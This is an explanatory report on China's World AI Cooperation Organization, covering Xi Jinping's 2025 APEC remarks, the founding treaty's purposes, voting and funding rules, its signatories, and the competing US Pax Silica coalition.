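# Xi Jinping's call at APEC 2025 for a World AI Cooperation Organization

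## What Xi said in Gyeongju and where the proposal came from

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that China proposed in July 2025. China's president, Xi Jinping, raised the proposal with other Asia-Pacific leaders at a meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed an agreement to found it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). China presents WAICO as a way to share AI technology and skills with poorer countries and to bring national AI rules and standards closer together. It was unclear from early on how far the body should go in writing rules, partly because officials and reporters rendered one sentence of Xi's speech quite differently.

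The Gyeongju meeting had no power to found an organization. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) is a forum on trade and economic matters with 21 members, including China, the United States, Japan and Russia. It calls them "economies" because they deal with one another as economic entities, and they include Hong Kong and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei). According to APEC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, members take on no treaty obligations. Their leaders meet once a year to set the forum's direction. APEC's *How we work* describes its decisions as non-binding and made by consensus, with every member's view given equal weight. The leaders could therefore welcome a Chinese proposal or pass over it, but they could not commit anyone to join. The meeting did give Xi an audience from a region that accounted for 50% of world trade and 61% of world output, according to Hairsine (2025) in *APEC summit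 adopts declarations on AI and demographic change*.

### From the 2023 Initiative to Li Qiang's speech

China had backed the idea of an international AI institution two years earlier. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a conference for the partners in China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The Initiative is a list of principles, some of which would be familiar to any government, such as testing AI systems according to their level of risk, keeping them under human control and protecting personal data.

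The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It calls for open-source release and opposes both "exclusive groups" that hold other countries back and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. Its closing paragraph anticipates WAICO by supporting talks, within the United Nations framework, on "an international institution to govern AI". WAICO, as China later proposed it, differs in being a separate organization that China set out to build with willing states, and in having "cooperation" rather than "governance" in its name.

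A plan followed in 2024 for capacity building, meaning training, technical help and shared tools that let a country develop or use AI itself. China Daily's *Cooperation makes AI public good for world* (2025) treats that plan and the WAICO proposal as successive steps in carrying out the 2023 Initiative.

Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, announced the proposal on 26 July 2025 in Shanghai, at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which the city hosts every July. Li argued that a few countries and companies held the key resources, and that if monopoly and restrictions continued, AI would become "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", in the translation TechCentral published. Li named no country, but the United States was restricting exports of high-end chips to China, which gave China an obvious interest in this argument.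 Sobhan (2025), in *China calls for global 'consensus' on AI regulation*, reported that Li spoke of short chip supply and limits on the exchange of talent. Li also acknowledged that the chip shortage was a major bottleneck. The argument also appeals to governments that have neither chips nor models and no stake in the quarrel between Washington and Beijing.

CGTN's *Premier Li Qiang* (2025) lists three parts of the offer: wider access to AI, joint innovation and common governance. China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, and would be more open with open-source technology. On the day of the announcement, Li was already calling for a global governance framework and rules with broad consensus. He wanted them early, as the title of Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025) indicates.

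*Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, cited unnamed "sources involved in the matter" who said China was "tentatively considering" Shanghai for WAICO. The same sources said WAICO would help developing countries build capacity, align countries' "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", and gradually produce a global framework and international standards for AI governance. Xi repeated the quoted list almost word for word in Gyeongju. China Daily's vocabulary column *每日一词* (2025) added a more commercial purpose, describing WAICO as a platform for matching supply and demand between China and other countries and among those countries themselves. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited all countries to join the preparatory work, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign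 Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025).

On 26 July the conference also released a separate document, the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, which does not mention WAICO. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the full text. The plan covers data centres and computing power, a cross-border open-source community, energy and water standards for AI, safety testing, and joint laboratories with developing countries. It relies on existing bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and the International Organization for Standardization for technical standards. It treats the United Nations as the main channel for governance and backs two UN mechanisms, a scientific panel and a global dialogue. China therefore proposed a new organization on the same day that it endorsed a plan leaving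 standards and governance talks largely to existing ones. Chinese officials said WAICO would supplement the UN's work.

### The speech of 1 November 2025

In *Jointly Forging a Sustainable and Brighter Future*, his speech to Session II on the summit's second day, Xi (2025) made three propositions. The first was to use digital technology and AI as a source of growth, with "safe and orderly" data flows and more cooperation on open-source technologies. In the second, on the green transition, he called for freer trade in clean technologies and for developed economies to keep supporting developing ones with money and know-how. In the third, on inclusive growth, he urged APEC members to take the lead in piloting a World Trade Organization agreement on electronic commerce and promised to promote the use of AI in health care.

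Xi discussed AI in a four-sentence paragraph under his first proposition. He began by saying that AI should serve the people of all countries and that its development should be "beneficial, safe and fair". In the only sentence on WAICO, he recalled that China has proposed the organization and said "we hope" it will supply the world with "public goods on AI". He named three fields in which countries would work together to that end: development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. He ended by offering to work with all APEC members on AI literacy and on the AI divide, the gap between countries that have computing power, models and skilled people and those that do not.

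Xi said very little about WAICO, though headlines presented his remarks as a push for a global body. He did not ask the other leaders to endorse or join it. His speech included no timetable, membership terms or budget, and did not mention Shanghai.

In Gyeongju, Xi himself presented a plan that the premier and the foreign ministry had previously promoted. Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC* (2025) described the remarks as his first on the initiative. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that China's top leader had never before formally put the proposal to a multilateral leaders' summit.

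### Whose words are whose

The Chinese text is the closest thing to a record of Xi's own wording. A Beijing city government website has the speech in Chinese and English, and credits the Chinese text to Xinhua and the English to the foreign ministry. The full English text that Xinhua distributed matches the ministry's except for minor differences in punctuation and spelling, so all the official English wording is the ministry's translation.

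The English translation is faithful, with small shifts. In Chinese, the list of three fields ends with *deng* (等), "and so on", which makes strategies, rules and standards examples of a longer list. The English omits this, so the list appears complete. China is also the only subject of the Chinese sentence, so a reader could take either China or the new organization as the future supplier of public goods. In the English, the supplier is the organization. Both versions include "governance rules" (*zhili guize*) among the subjects on which countries would cooperate, and neither gives WAICO the power to make them.

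China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also issued a summary that evening, *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2025), which leaves out the rules. It says only that China has proposed WAICO "to provide the international community with public goods on AI". The phrase is Xi's, in the ministry's English, but the ministry cut the three fields of cooperation and the words "we hope". The summary shortens most of the speech, so there is no need to suspect a motive. Still, anyone who relied on it would think of WAICO as only a supplier of technology and training.

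News agency reports gave the opposite impression. Reuters reported Xi as saying that WAICO "could set governance rules and boost cooperation". Cooperation on rules might mean comparing national laws, bringing them into line or negotiating common ones, and "set" is the strongest reading. The word is Reuters' own, though it has some support in the comments Xinhua's sources made in July about a global framework and international standards. Regan, in *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*, for CNN, likewise wrote of a global body "to govern" AI, while Hairsine wrote only of an organization "to cooperate".

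Reuters also reported Xi as saying that WAICO would make AI itself a "public good for the international community". In the official text, the organization provides public goods *on* AI, which is a smaller promise. Reuters seems to have translated from the Chinese, since its other quotations also differ from the ministry's English. Its wording here sounds closer to Li's remarks in July than to Xi's in November.

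Republication distorted the Reuters report further. In the copy on the site of DZRH, a Philippine broadcaster, Reuters contrasted China's initiative with the United States, which "has rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies". The version printed by the Emirati newspaper Aletihad omits the United States from the sentence, so Reuters appears to describe "an initiative Beijing unveiled this year to regulate AI in international bodies". Rules were on WAICO's agenda in both the July sources and the Gyeongju speech, but Xi never called it a regulator. Reuters correctly attributed the detail about Shanghai to Chinese officials.

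### "Public goods" in two vocabularies

The official versions all keep the phrase "public goods on AI". In economics, a public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and one person's use leaves no less for the next. The textbook example is the light from a lighthouse.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download, comes close to being a public good. Users can copy it without depriving each other, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Advanced chips are not public goods, because a processor busy with one laboratory's job is not free for another's, and a manufacturer can refuse to sell it or a government can forbid its export. Large models also need chips to run, so free weights do little for a health ministry with no computing power.

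Chinese diplomats use the phrase more loosely, for something supplied for all countries to use. In 2025 it covered several things. Li said that AI should become an "international public good", and the Action Plan opens by calling it one already. China Daily's column applied the label to WAICO, while Xi applied it to what WAICO would provide. A Chinese-language report from Fudan University discusses China's supply of such goods in terms of open-source models, training projects and digital infrastructure. Digital infrastructure includes data centres, which, like chips, are not public goods in the strict sense. A government reading Xi's sentence could not tell whether to expect free software, which costs China little to share, or computing time, which someone has to pay for and ration.

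### What the leaders adopted

Donald Trump met Xi on 30 October, agreed to ease the trade war between their countries and flew home. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent represented the United States in his place during the discussions, Regan reported, and AP (2025) lists Bessent in the leaders' group photograph on 1 November, when AI was on the agenda.

In the Gyeongju Declaration (APEC, 2025), leaders recognized AI's potential to reshape economies and endorsed a separate APEC AI Initiative for 2026–2030. Neither text mentions WAICO.

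The AI Initiative is modest and, under APEC's rules, voluntary. Its three goals are to help AI spread through members' economies, to build skills among officials, firms, workers and consumers, and to attract investment in data centres and power supply. Common rules for AI are not among the goals, and the leaders acknowledged members' "different approaches to their respective AI policies". The initiative relies mostly on measures that no government needs to refuse: voluntary reviews of how ready each economy is, exchanges of good practice, a yearly progress check and a final review in 2030.

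In the text, the leaders did acknowledge one national project, South Korea's decision to set up an Asia-Pacific AI Center for training and information-sharing, which Korea will fund and run by itself. They also mentioned "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies", a phrase vague enough that China could take it to include WAICO without the United States having to agree. The omission of WAICO by name is weak evidence of resistance among the leaders, because APEC works by consensus and one unwilling member would have been enough to keep the name out. Xi also did not ask in his speech for it to be included.

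## What the organization is designed to do and how it would decide

In the eight months after Gyeongju, China turned its proposal into a treaty. The work sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI capacity building at the UN's headquarters in New York, according to Caixin Global's summary of the launch. On 17 June 2026, at a press conference held by the Chinese cabinet's information office on a white paper about global governance, China said it was accelerating WAICO's establishment, CGTN (2026) reported. In a notice the same day, Fudan University said it expected preparations to "continue to move forward" at the July conference, but did not mention a signing. A month later, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs'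 *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). More envoys signed on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and the total reached 38 by mid-August.

### Xi's speech of 17 July 2026

In Gyeongju, Xi gave the organization one hopeful sentence. When he opened WAIC the day after the signing, he declared that WAICO "has come into being in Shanghai" and called it a milestone in the history of AI (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*).

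Xi returned to the three fields from the Gyeongju sentence and added a goal. He wanted countries to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards to form "a consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". That goes well beyond cooperation for the sake of public goods, though Li Qiang had asked for much the same a year earlier. Xi did not assign this task to WAICO. He raised it in a passage on multilateralism and the UN, several paragraphs before he mentioned the new organization.

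Xi was clearer than he had been in Gyeongju about who would supply the public goods. He described China as the provider and listed WAICO among its contributions, along with the 2023 Initiative and a UN resolution on capacity building.

Xi then made three promises on China's behalf for the next five years, and gave WAICO no part in carrying them out. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, which comes to fewer than ten a year for each country if they are spread evenly. It would build centres for applying AI with six regional and political groupings, including the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations and BRICS. It would also help 30 countries use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system. Xi did not mention computing time, leaving it unclear whether the "public goods" spoken of at Gyeongju included it.

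### Purposes and functions

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, went through the founding agreement's main articles in August 2026. Article 2, in his paraphrase, gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI in a human-centred way and make it available to all;
- to widen international cooperation and build an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development;
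- to narrow the AI divide by making technology and services easier to obtain;
- to deal collectively with AI's risks and promote AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

The second purpose restates China's complaint about export controls in treaty language. A member that cannot buy advanced chips could quote the article in a Council debate but could do little else with it, because a statement of purpose does not oblige anyone to sell and the main country restricting the chips has not signed.

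Article 3 confines WAICO to civilian AI. Such limits are common in this field (the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence), and this one probably made it easier for governments with militaries to sign. The limit is harder to apply to AI than to most technologies because the same general-purpose model can summarize hospital records and satellite images of an airfield. WAICO's Council will have to decide whether "civilian" refers to the model, the user or the project.

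The same article lists six functions for WAICO. The organization is to run a platform that matches supply with demand among its members, which is the commercial purpose China Daily's column described in 2025. It is to strengthen cooperation on capacity building and on science and technology, including joint work on open-source software. It is also to work with other international organizations and promote convergence with the UN's process on AI governance.

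The remaining function resolves part of the argument over Xi's wording in Gyeongju. WAICO is to "align and coordinate" development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, build consensus on policy, promote interoperability and share good practice. Its work therefore includes rules, and anyone who took it for a training scheme was wrong. But aligning rules presupposes that somebody else has made them, so Reuters' verb, "set", is still too strong. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a grouping of communications authorities in former Soviet states, also uses stronger wording. It lists "harmonizing technical standards" among the main functions, which sounds more like producing a single standard than keeping several compatible.

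Magliveras thinks WAICO might go further and produce "hard law", meaning rules that bind states, through principles and guidelines that would not need a new treaty. The functions he lists are a weak basis for this. An international organization has the powers its members give it, expressly or by implication, and a power to coordinate national rules does not obviously imply a power to override them. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1949 that the UN has the implied powers it needs to do its job, so the Council could make a similar argument, but it would still have to persuade outvoted members to comply.

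Technical standards can spread without legal force. If a ministry trains its staff on Chinese models, builds its services on them and buys equipment that works with them, it has a practical reason to adopt the standards those models use. WAICO seems more likely to gain influence this way than through binding rules, and doing so would require only coordination.

### What WAICO could do about AI risk

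The agreement deals with risk mainly in its fourth purpose, and none of its six functions is specific to safety. Members could use the function on rules and standards to compare how they test models or to agree on a common way of reporting accidents.

WAICO's listed functions include no power to inspect, license or sanction. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which people often propose as a model for AI, sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check states' declarations against what they find. If a laboratory in a WAICO member country trained a model that other members considered dangerous, they could raise the matter in the Council and ask for information. The listed functions would not let the organization's staff enter the data centre, stop the training run or penalize the state that allowed it.

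Xi's own language on risk was stronger than this. In Shanghai he called on countries in general to adopt laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI stays "always under human control". In the closing lines of the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026), he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve their measures against losing control of it. In the same paragraph as the warning about human control, he also asked them to oppose stretching the idea of national security in AI, which is how China usually describes American chip controls.

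An organization with inspectors would have attracted fewer signatures, and China may not have wanted foreign inspectors in its own laboratories. But a body that can only coordinate depends on its members already wanting to act. For example, early warning works only if the state with the problem reports it.

### The Council and the Secretariat

Article 5 creates two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes the decisions and, under Article 6, elects a chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". Magliveras notes that the agreement does not define the chairperson's powers and presumes that the Council's rules of procedure will do so. The Council may also set up subsidiary bodies. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, has offered to host a regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global.

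This structure is lighter than that of many larger organizations, which put a small executive board between the full membership and the staff so that some governments oversee the work throughout the year. Unless WAICO's Council creates something similar, the Secretariat in Shanghai will do much of the work between plenaries with little supervision. Who appoints and pays its staff will therefore matter a good deal.

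### How a vote would work

Under Article 7, the Council can make decisions only when two-thirds of all member states are present. It first seeks consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", a draft passes if two-thirds of the members present and voting support it. Magliveras describes no veto and no weighting of votes by population or money, so China has one vote like every other member.

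Two-thirds of 29 members is 19.33, so 20 must attend. Two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 14 must vote in favour. Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but 13 out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds. The table gives the numbers for three membership sizes, assuming nobody abstains.

| Member states | Needed for a quorum | Votes to pass with a bare quorum | Votes to pass with everyone present |
|---|---|---|---|
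| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

With a bare quorum, slightly fewer than half of all members can carry a decision (14 of 29, or 18 of 38). If all 38 attend and vote, 13 can block a decision by voting against it. Thirteen members could also block it by staying away, since the remaining 25 would be too few for a quorum. China cannot pass or block anything alone under these rules. It would need a dozen allies to block a decision in a full Council of 38, and it would probably find them because it invited all the other members.

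Abstentions could further reduce the number of votes needed. In the UN General Assembly, "present and voting" covers only members who vote yes or no. If WAICO follows that practice and five of 20 members present abstain, ten votes from the other 15 would be enough to pass a decision.

Three ratifications are enough to start the organization, and Magliveras points out that the quorum would then be two. Decisions require two-thirds of the vote, so if only two members are present and both vote, both must agree. Magliveras's warning that a decision could pass "with only one member in favour" therefore holds only if the other member abstains and abstentions do not count. Even then, a member willing to abstain would usually have let the draft through by consensus.

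His broader worry about a tiny Council is better founded. The agreement leaves the Council to settle many matters, including its own rules of procedure, the financial regulations, the scale of contributions and the approval of new members. Two or three states could decide all of these before the others finished ratifying. The others could change the rules later, but only with a two-thirds majority.

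### Who pays

Under Article 9, members pay annual contributions, and governments, international organizations, companies, individuals and other entities may give money or assistance. WAICO may also keep "lawful revenue generated from cooperative projects", which Magliveras takes to mean it could sell services to members and outsiders.

The Council sets annual contributions on a scale based on each member's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Union has ten contribution classes and an extra one for its least developed members. In a system of this kind, each class is worth a certain number of units, and the organization divides its budget by the total number of units to find the price of one. For example, a hypothetical organization with 15 members might have one in a class worth 20 units, four in a class worth five and ten in a class worth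 one, for a total of 50 units. If its budget were $10 million, each unit would cost $200,000, so the largest member would pay $4 million, the middle four $1 million each and the smallest ten $200,000 each.

Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. It may have saved them a negotiation, since governments already have a postal class and know roughly what it implies. Classes also limit the ratio between the largest and smallest contributions. Under the UN's main scale, which follows national income much more closely, China would pay far more than almost any other signatory. But the agreement lets the Council consider economic development and capacity to pay, so the final scale could differ considerably from the postal one.

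If regular contributions stay modest, gifts become important. A cloud company might offer computing time, or a model developer might pay for a training centre. The agreement requires that the Council approve any gift and that the gift not "prejudice, restrict, distort, or alter" WAICO's purposes, objectives or functions. The Council would presumably judge whether a gift meets the second condition, so in practice that condition adds little to the first. The Council could still write stricter rules into its financial regulations, such as publishing every donation or capping what one donor can give.

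The rules are less clear for members that want to give extra. Magliveras presumes that the "governments" in the list of donors are those of non-members. If so, the conditions on gifts may not cover voluntary payments from members, including China, the host and most likely large donor. China's promises of July 2026 already fit that pattern, since China itself will fund and run what it promised.

### Joining, leaving and starting work

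Article 10 opens membership to all states, and Magliveras found no criteria for admission. States that did not sign can accede later with the Council's approval. Because only states can join, Hong Kong and Taiwan, both APEC members, have no seats of their own.

A member can leave under Article 17 by giving at least one year's written notice, but it must still meet its earlier obligations, including unpaid contributions. Because members can leave and the organization has no sanctions, membership is a fairly light commitment. A government that disliked the Council's direction could attend fewer meetings, ignore the guidelines and eventually leave.

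The organization is also easy to start, because Article 15 brings the agreement into force after only three ratifications. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute required 18. The low threshold spares China a long wait while parliaments deliberate, but WAICO could then exist in law with too few members to coordinate much. Magliveras thinks its future would be in doubt if membership then failed to grow.

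Chinese statements tend to skip the steps between signing the treaty and its entry into force. The ministry treated the first 29 signatories as founding members from the day they signed, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) described the body as already created. Signing shows that a government intends to join, but the government cannot vote in the Council or be billed by the Secretariat until it has ratified the treaty and the treaty is in force.

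China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). The one-sentence decision published by Xinhua attaches no reservation or declaration. China was the first signatory to ratify, so the agreement then needed two more ratifications. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still described WAICO as something China was preparing. Xinhua reported Guo as saying that China would keep working to get the organization running and would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. Guo gave no date for the first Council meeting and named nobody to lead the Secretariat.

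## How other governments responded

No other APEC leader appears to have publicly supported or opposed Xi's proposal in Gyeongju. Xi had not asked them to respond, and Trump, whose government was the most likely to object, had already flown home.

About five weeks before Xi's call, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to bring AI under centralized control. He was objecting to global AI governance in general, and the United States was unlikely to look more favourably on a Chinese-led organization with rules on its agenda. South Korea was promoting its own AI centre at the summit, and as host it needed Beijing and Washington to agree on a declaration. Neither South Korea nor Japan seems to have commented on WAICO. It is hard to infer much from their silence, because in November 2025 there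 was not yet an organization to join.

### Who signed

Twenty-nine governments signed a treaty establishing the organization on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among them. Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to the ceremony, according to *China's WAICO and the Contest to Shape the Global AI Order*, published by India's World.

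Eight more states signed two weeks later. Dominica's ambassador to China signed on 30 July, and representatives of Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Brunei and Togo sent ministers, while Vietnam sent its chargé d'affaires, the diplomat who runs an embassy in the ambassador's absence. Vietnam may have wanted to draw less attention to its signature, which has the same legal effect whatever the signer's rank.

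*China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited the South China Morning Post on 19 August for the figure of 38 signatories. The fullest list names 37 of them and is an annex to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, published by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. SESEC counts 16 signatories in Asia (including Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia).

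The table compares those 37 states with the membership of six groupings. The BRICS row counts Saudi Arabia as a member, although its status is ambiguous.

| Grouping | Members on the list of 37 | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Cooperation Organisation | 9 of 10 | India |
| ASEAN | 7 of 11 | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste |
| BRICS | 7 of 11 | India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
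| APEC | 6 of 21 | United States, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore |
| European Union | 0 of 27 | all |
| G7 | 0 of 7 | all |

The list of signatories most closely matches the membership of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that China and Russia lead. Every member except India signed. Only six of the APEC members Xi addressed in Gyeongju have signed: China itself, Russia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam and Brunei. Vietnam and Brunei joined in the second batch. Thirteen APEC members have not signed, not counting Hong Kong and Taiwan, which cannot join.

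SESEC cites an estimate from a Chinese science-exchange centre that the 37 signatories cover nearly half of the world's territory and people. That estimate is generous on population, since ordinary figures put the share at about two-fifths. China alone accounts for more than 40% of the group's population. Population is also a poor measure of the group's technical weight, since most of the signatories, as SESEC points out, have limited technological capabilities.

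### What the signatories hope to get

Ethiopia gave general reasons for joining WAICO. In a statement three days after the signing, its innovation ministry said that membership "reflects the country's growing commitment" to AI, digital transformation and international cooperation on technology, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). The ministry praised WAICO's aim of making AI beneficial, safe and fair, in wording similar to the Chinese announcement. It did not name any project, sum of money or service that Ethiopia expected to receive.

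Ali Amer Al Shidhani, the undersecretary who signed for Oman, expected membership to strengthen the country's AI capabilities, help it exchange knowledge with other members and give it access to the latest technologies and research. Ameerudheen (2026), in *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*, reported these hopes and another, that Oman would help shape international rules. Al Shidhani also stressed that Oman presents its views at technology forums in both the East and the West, so it seems to have seen WAICO as an additional forum and not as a choice of China over other countries.

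Few of the signatories can build advanced AI without outside help, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba publish open-weight models that cost far less to run than the leading American ones. India's World cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. In the last week of June 2026, Chinese models there processed 25 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), 78% more than American models. The magazine overstates these figures by calling them global usage, because many people and companies use American models directly rather than through OpenRouter. Still, the figures show that developers who can easily switch between models often choose Chinese ones.

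Governments had reasons to sign beyond cheap software, since they can download those models without joining. Membership may bring training and help using the models, and it gives a small state an equal vote in the Council. It also costs little at first.

Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, which is not on the list of 37, told a panel at WAIC that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and argued that countries must first be able to take advantage of the technology's opportunities. Many poorer governments would probably agree, having watched richer ones hold summits about the risks of systems that poorer countries could not afford to build.

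Outside analysts are warier of the bargain because a ministry that adopts Chinese models and the standards that come with them will find both expensive to replace. Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, told India's World that China's openness is better understood as a willingness to spread Chinese capabilities than as free access to the Chinese market or free flow of information. China keeps tight controls on content and data at home. SESEC, whose European sponsors have an interest in who writes technical standards, leaves open whether WAICO will be pluralist or will in practice lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

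### The American alternative

The United States, like China, wants other countries to use its technology. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told a summit in New Delhi in early 2026 that Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from the chips up. But it attaches political conditions. It has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, and access increasingly depends on whether Washington trusts the buyer.

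The conditions on access to American AI can also change quickly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreign nationals' access to two models from the American company Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the controls once further safeguards were in place. Governments deciding whether to sign a treaty in Shanghai a few weeks later had a recent example of the risk of depending on a single supplier.

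The main diplomatic initiative for this policy is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025. It is a non-binding framework for securing AI supply chains, from critical minerals to semiconductors and AI models. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a looser American document, the "AI Opportunity Statement". The signatories included Pax Silica members and other countries that wanted to work with Washington on AI.

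WAICO is a treaty organization open to any state, while Pax Silica has only a declaration and a selected membership. But the United States, Pax Silica's leading member, controls many of the things the other members want. A country that leaves WAICO loses a vote and some training places, while one that falls out with Washington might find it harder to buy the best chips, which WAICO cannot supply.

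### The letter to 35 governments

In August the State Department drafted a letter telling those 35 governments to choose between the American coalition and China's framework. Reuters saw the internal draft and was the first to report it. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), the department warned that countries joining China's framework would probably lose their place in the American coalition. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it wrote, urging the governments to "choose deliberately". The department refused to comment on the leak.

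It is unclear whether the department ever sent the letter. Stanciuc's headline says Washington is telling countries to choose, but the article says only that Washington was drafting a letter. A leaked draft can still communicate some of the demand, since the 35 governments could all read about it in the news. It also leaves the department free to soften or drop the demand without publicly backing down.

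The officials described signing the Pax Silica declaration as "a commitment" and more than a "membership subscription", but the declaration is non-binding, and countries joined it to cooperate on supply chains. This weakens the argument in the draft, because buying minerals from one partner does not obviously prevent a government from attending AI training run by another. Washington would have a stronger case if it limited the demand to sensitive matters, such as whether a country that receives American chips also gives Chinese companies access to the data centres that hold them. That is a real security question, and a government could answer it without giving up its seat in Shanghai.

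China replied on 19 August, when foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China did not want to take sides or form camps on AI and that each country "has the right to choose its partners". Lin also called for respect for each country's digital sovereignty, an idea China had set out in a July position paper for a UN meeting on cybersecurity. Stanciuc quotes the paper's statement that countries have the right to choose their own paths of technological development, and traces the idea to the 2023 Initiative.

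The reply suits China, which gains whenever a partner of the United States joins WAICO and so can easily defend everyone's freedom to belong to both groups. Nobody has tested how far China would defend a member's freedom to refuse Chinese technology. Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models. If it imposed them, its partners would face the same kind of uncertainty that the American controls created in June.

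### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It borders Russia and China and has long tried to stay on good terms with both of them and with the West. It also has minerals that the United States wants to get from outside China, which makes it useful to Pax Silica.

Kazakhstan appears genuinely interested in WAICO. The regional office it has offered to host would bring jobs and some standing as a technology centre for Central Asia. Hosting the office would also make it difficult for Kazakhstan to withdraw quietly, because it would have to close the office as well as stop attending meetings.

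The United States objects that, as one official put it, a country cannot remain a trusted partner in one bloc while taking part in its rival. If Washington acts on that and drops Kazakhstan, it loses a mineral supplier and pushes the country closer to China. If it lets Kazakhstan stay, the other recipients can reasonably conclude that it won't enforce the warning. Washington therefore has good reason to avoid having to choose, which may be why it is so unclear what will happen to the letter.

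Kazakhstan can also delay, by postponing ratification until it sees what each side offers. Whether it ratifies will be better evidence of its choice than its signature was. The same is true of any other state hoping to keep both options.

### Governments that stayed out

India is the most important developing country that did not sign. It sent a delegation to WAIC led by a joint secretary, a civil servant some way below ministerial rank. According to India's World, India was the only founding member of BRICS to stay out, and it did so because of poor relations with China and concern about Chinese influence in critical technologies. India had also joined Pax Silica in February 2026.

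Although India has stayed out of the organisation, its start-ups often begin building a product on a leading American model and then move to a Chinese one to save money. Executives cited by Nikkei Asia said the switch can cut deployment costs roughly tenfold. India's own programme has been slow to provide an alternative, having spent ₹3.79 billion of the ₹20 billion allocated for AI in the year to March 2026. Sameer Patil, also of the Observer Research Foundation, worries about dependence on either the United States or China because "access can be shut down overnight".

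India may not be able to ignore WAICO, because China plans to expand it through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and India belongs to both. If other members bring positions agreed in WAICO to those groups' meetings, India will have to respond to proposals it had no vote on. It could also object to them there, which gives it some leverage that Western non-members lack.

Most other non-signatories have said less, and the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Singapore seem to have published no reasons for staying out. Japan and South Korea's choice is unsurprising because both belong to Pax Silica. Their membership does not prove that American pressure decided the matter, because the draft letter came a month after the signing.

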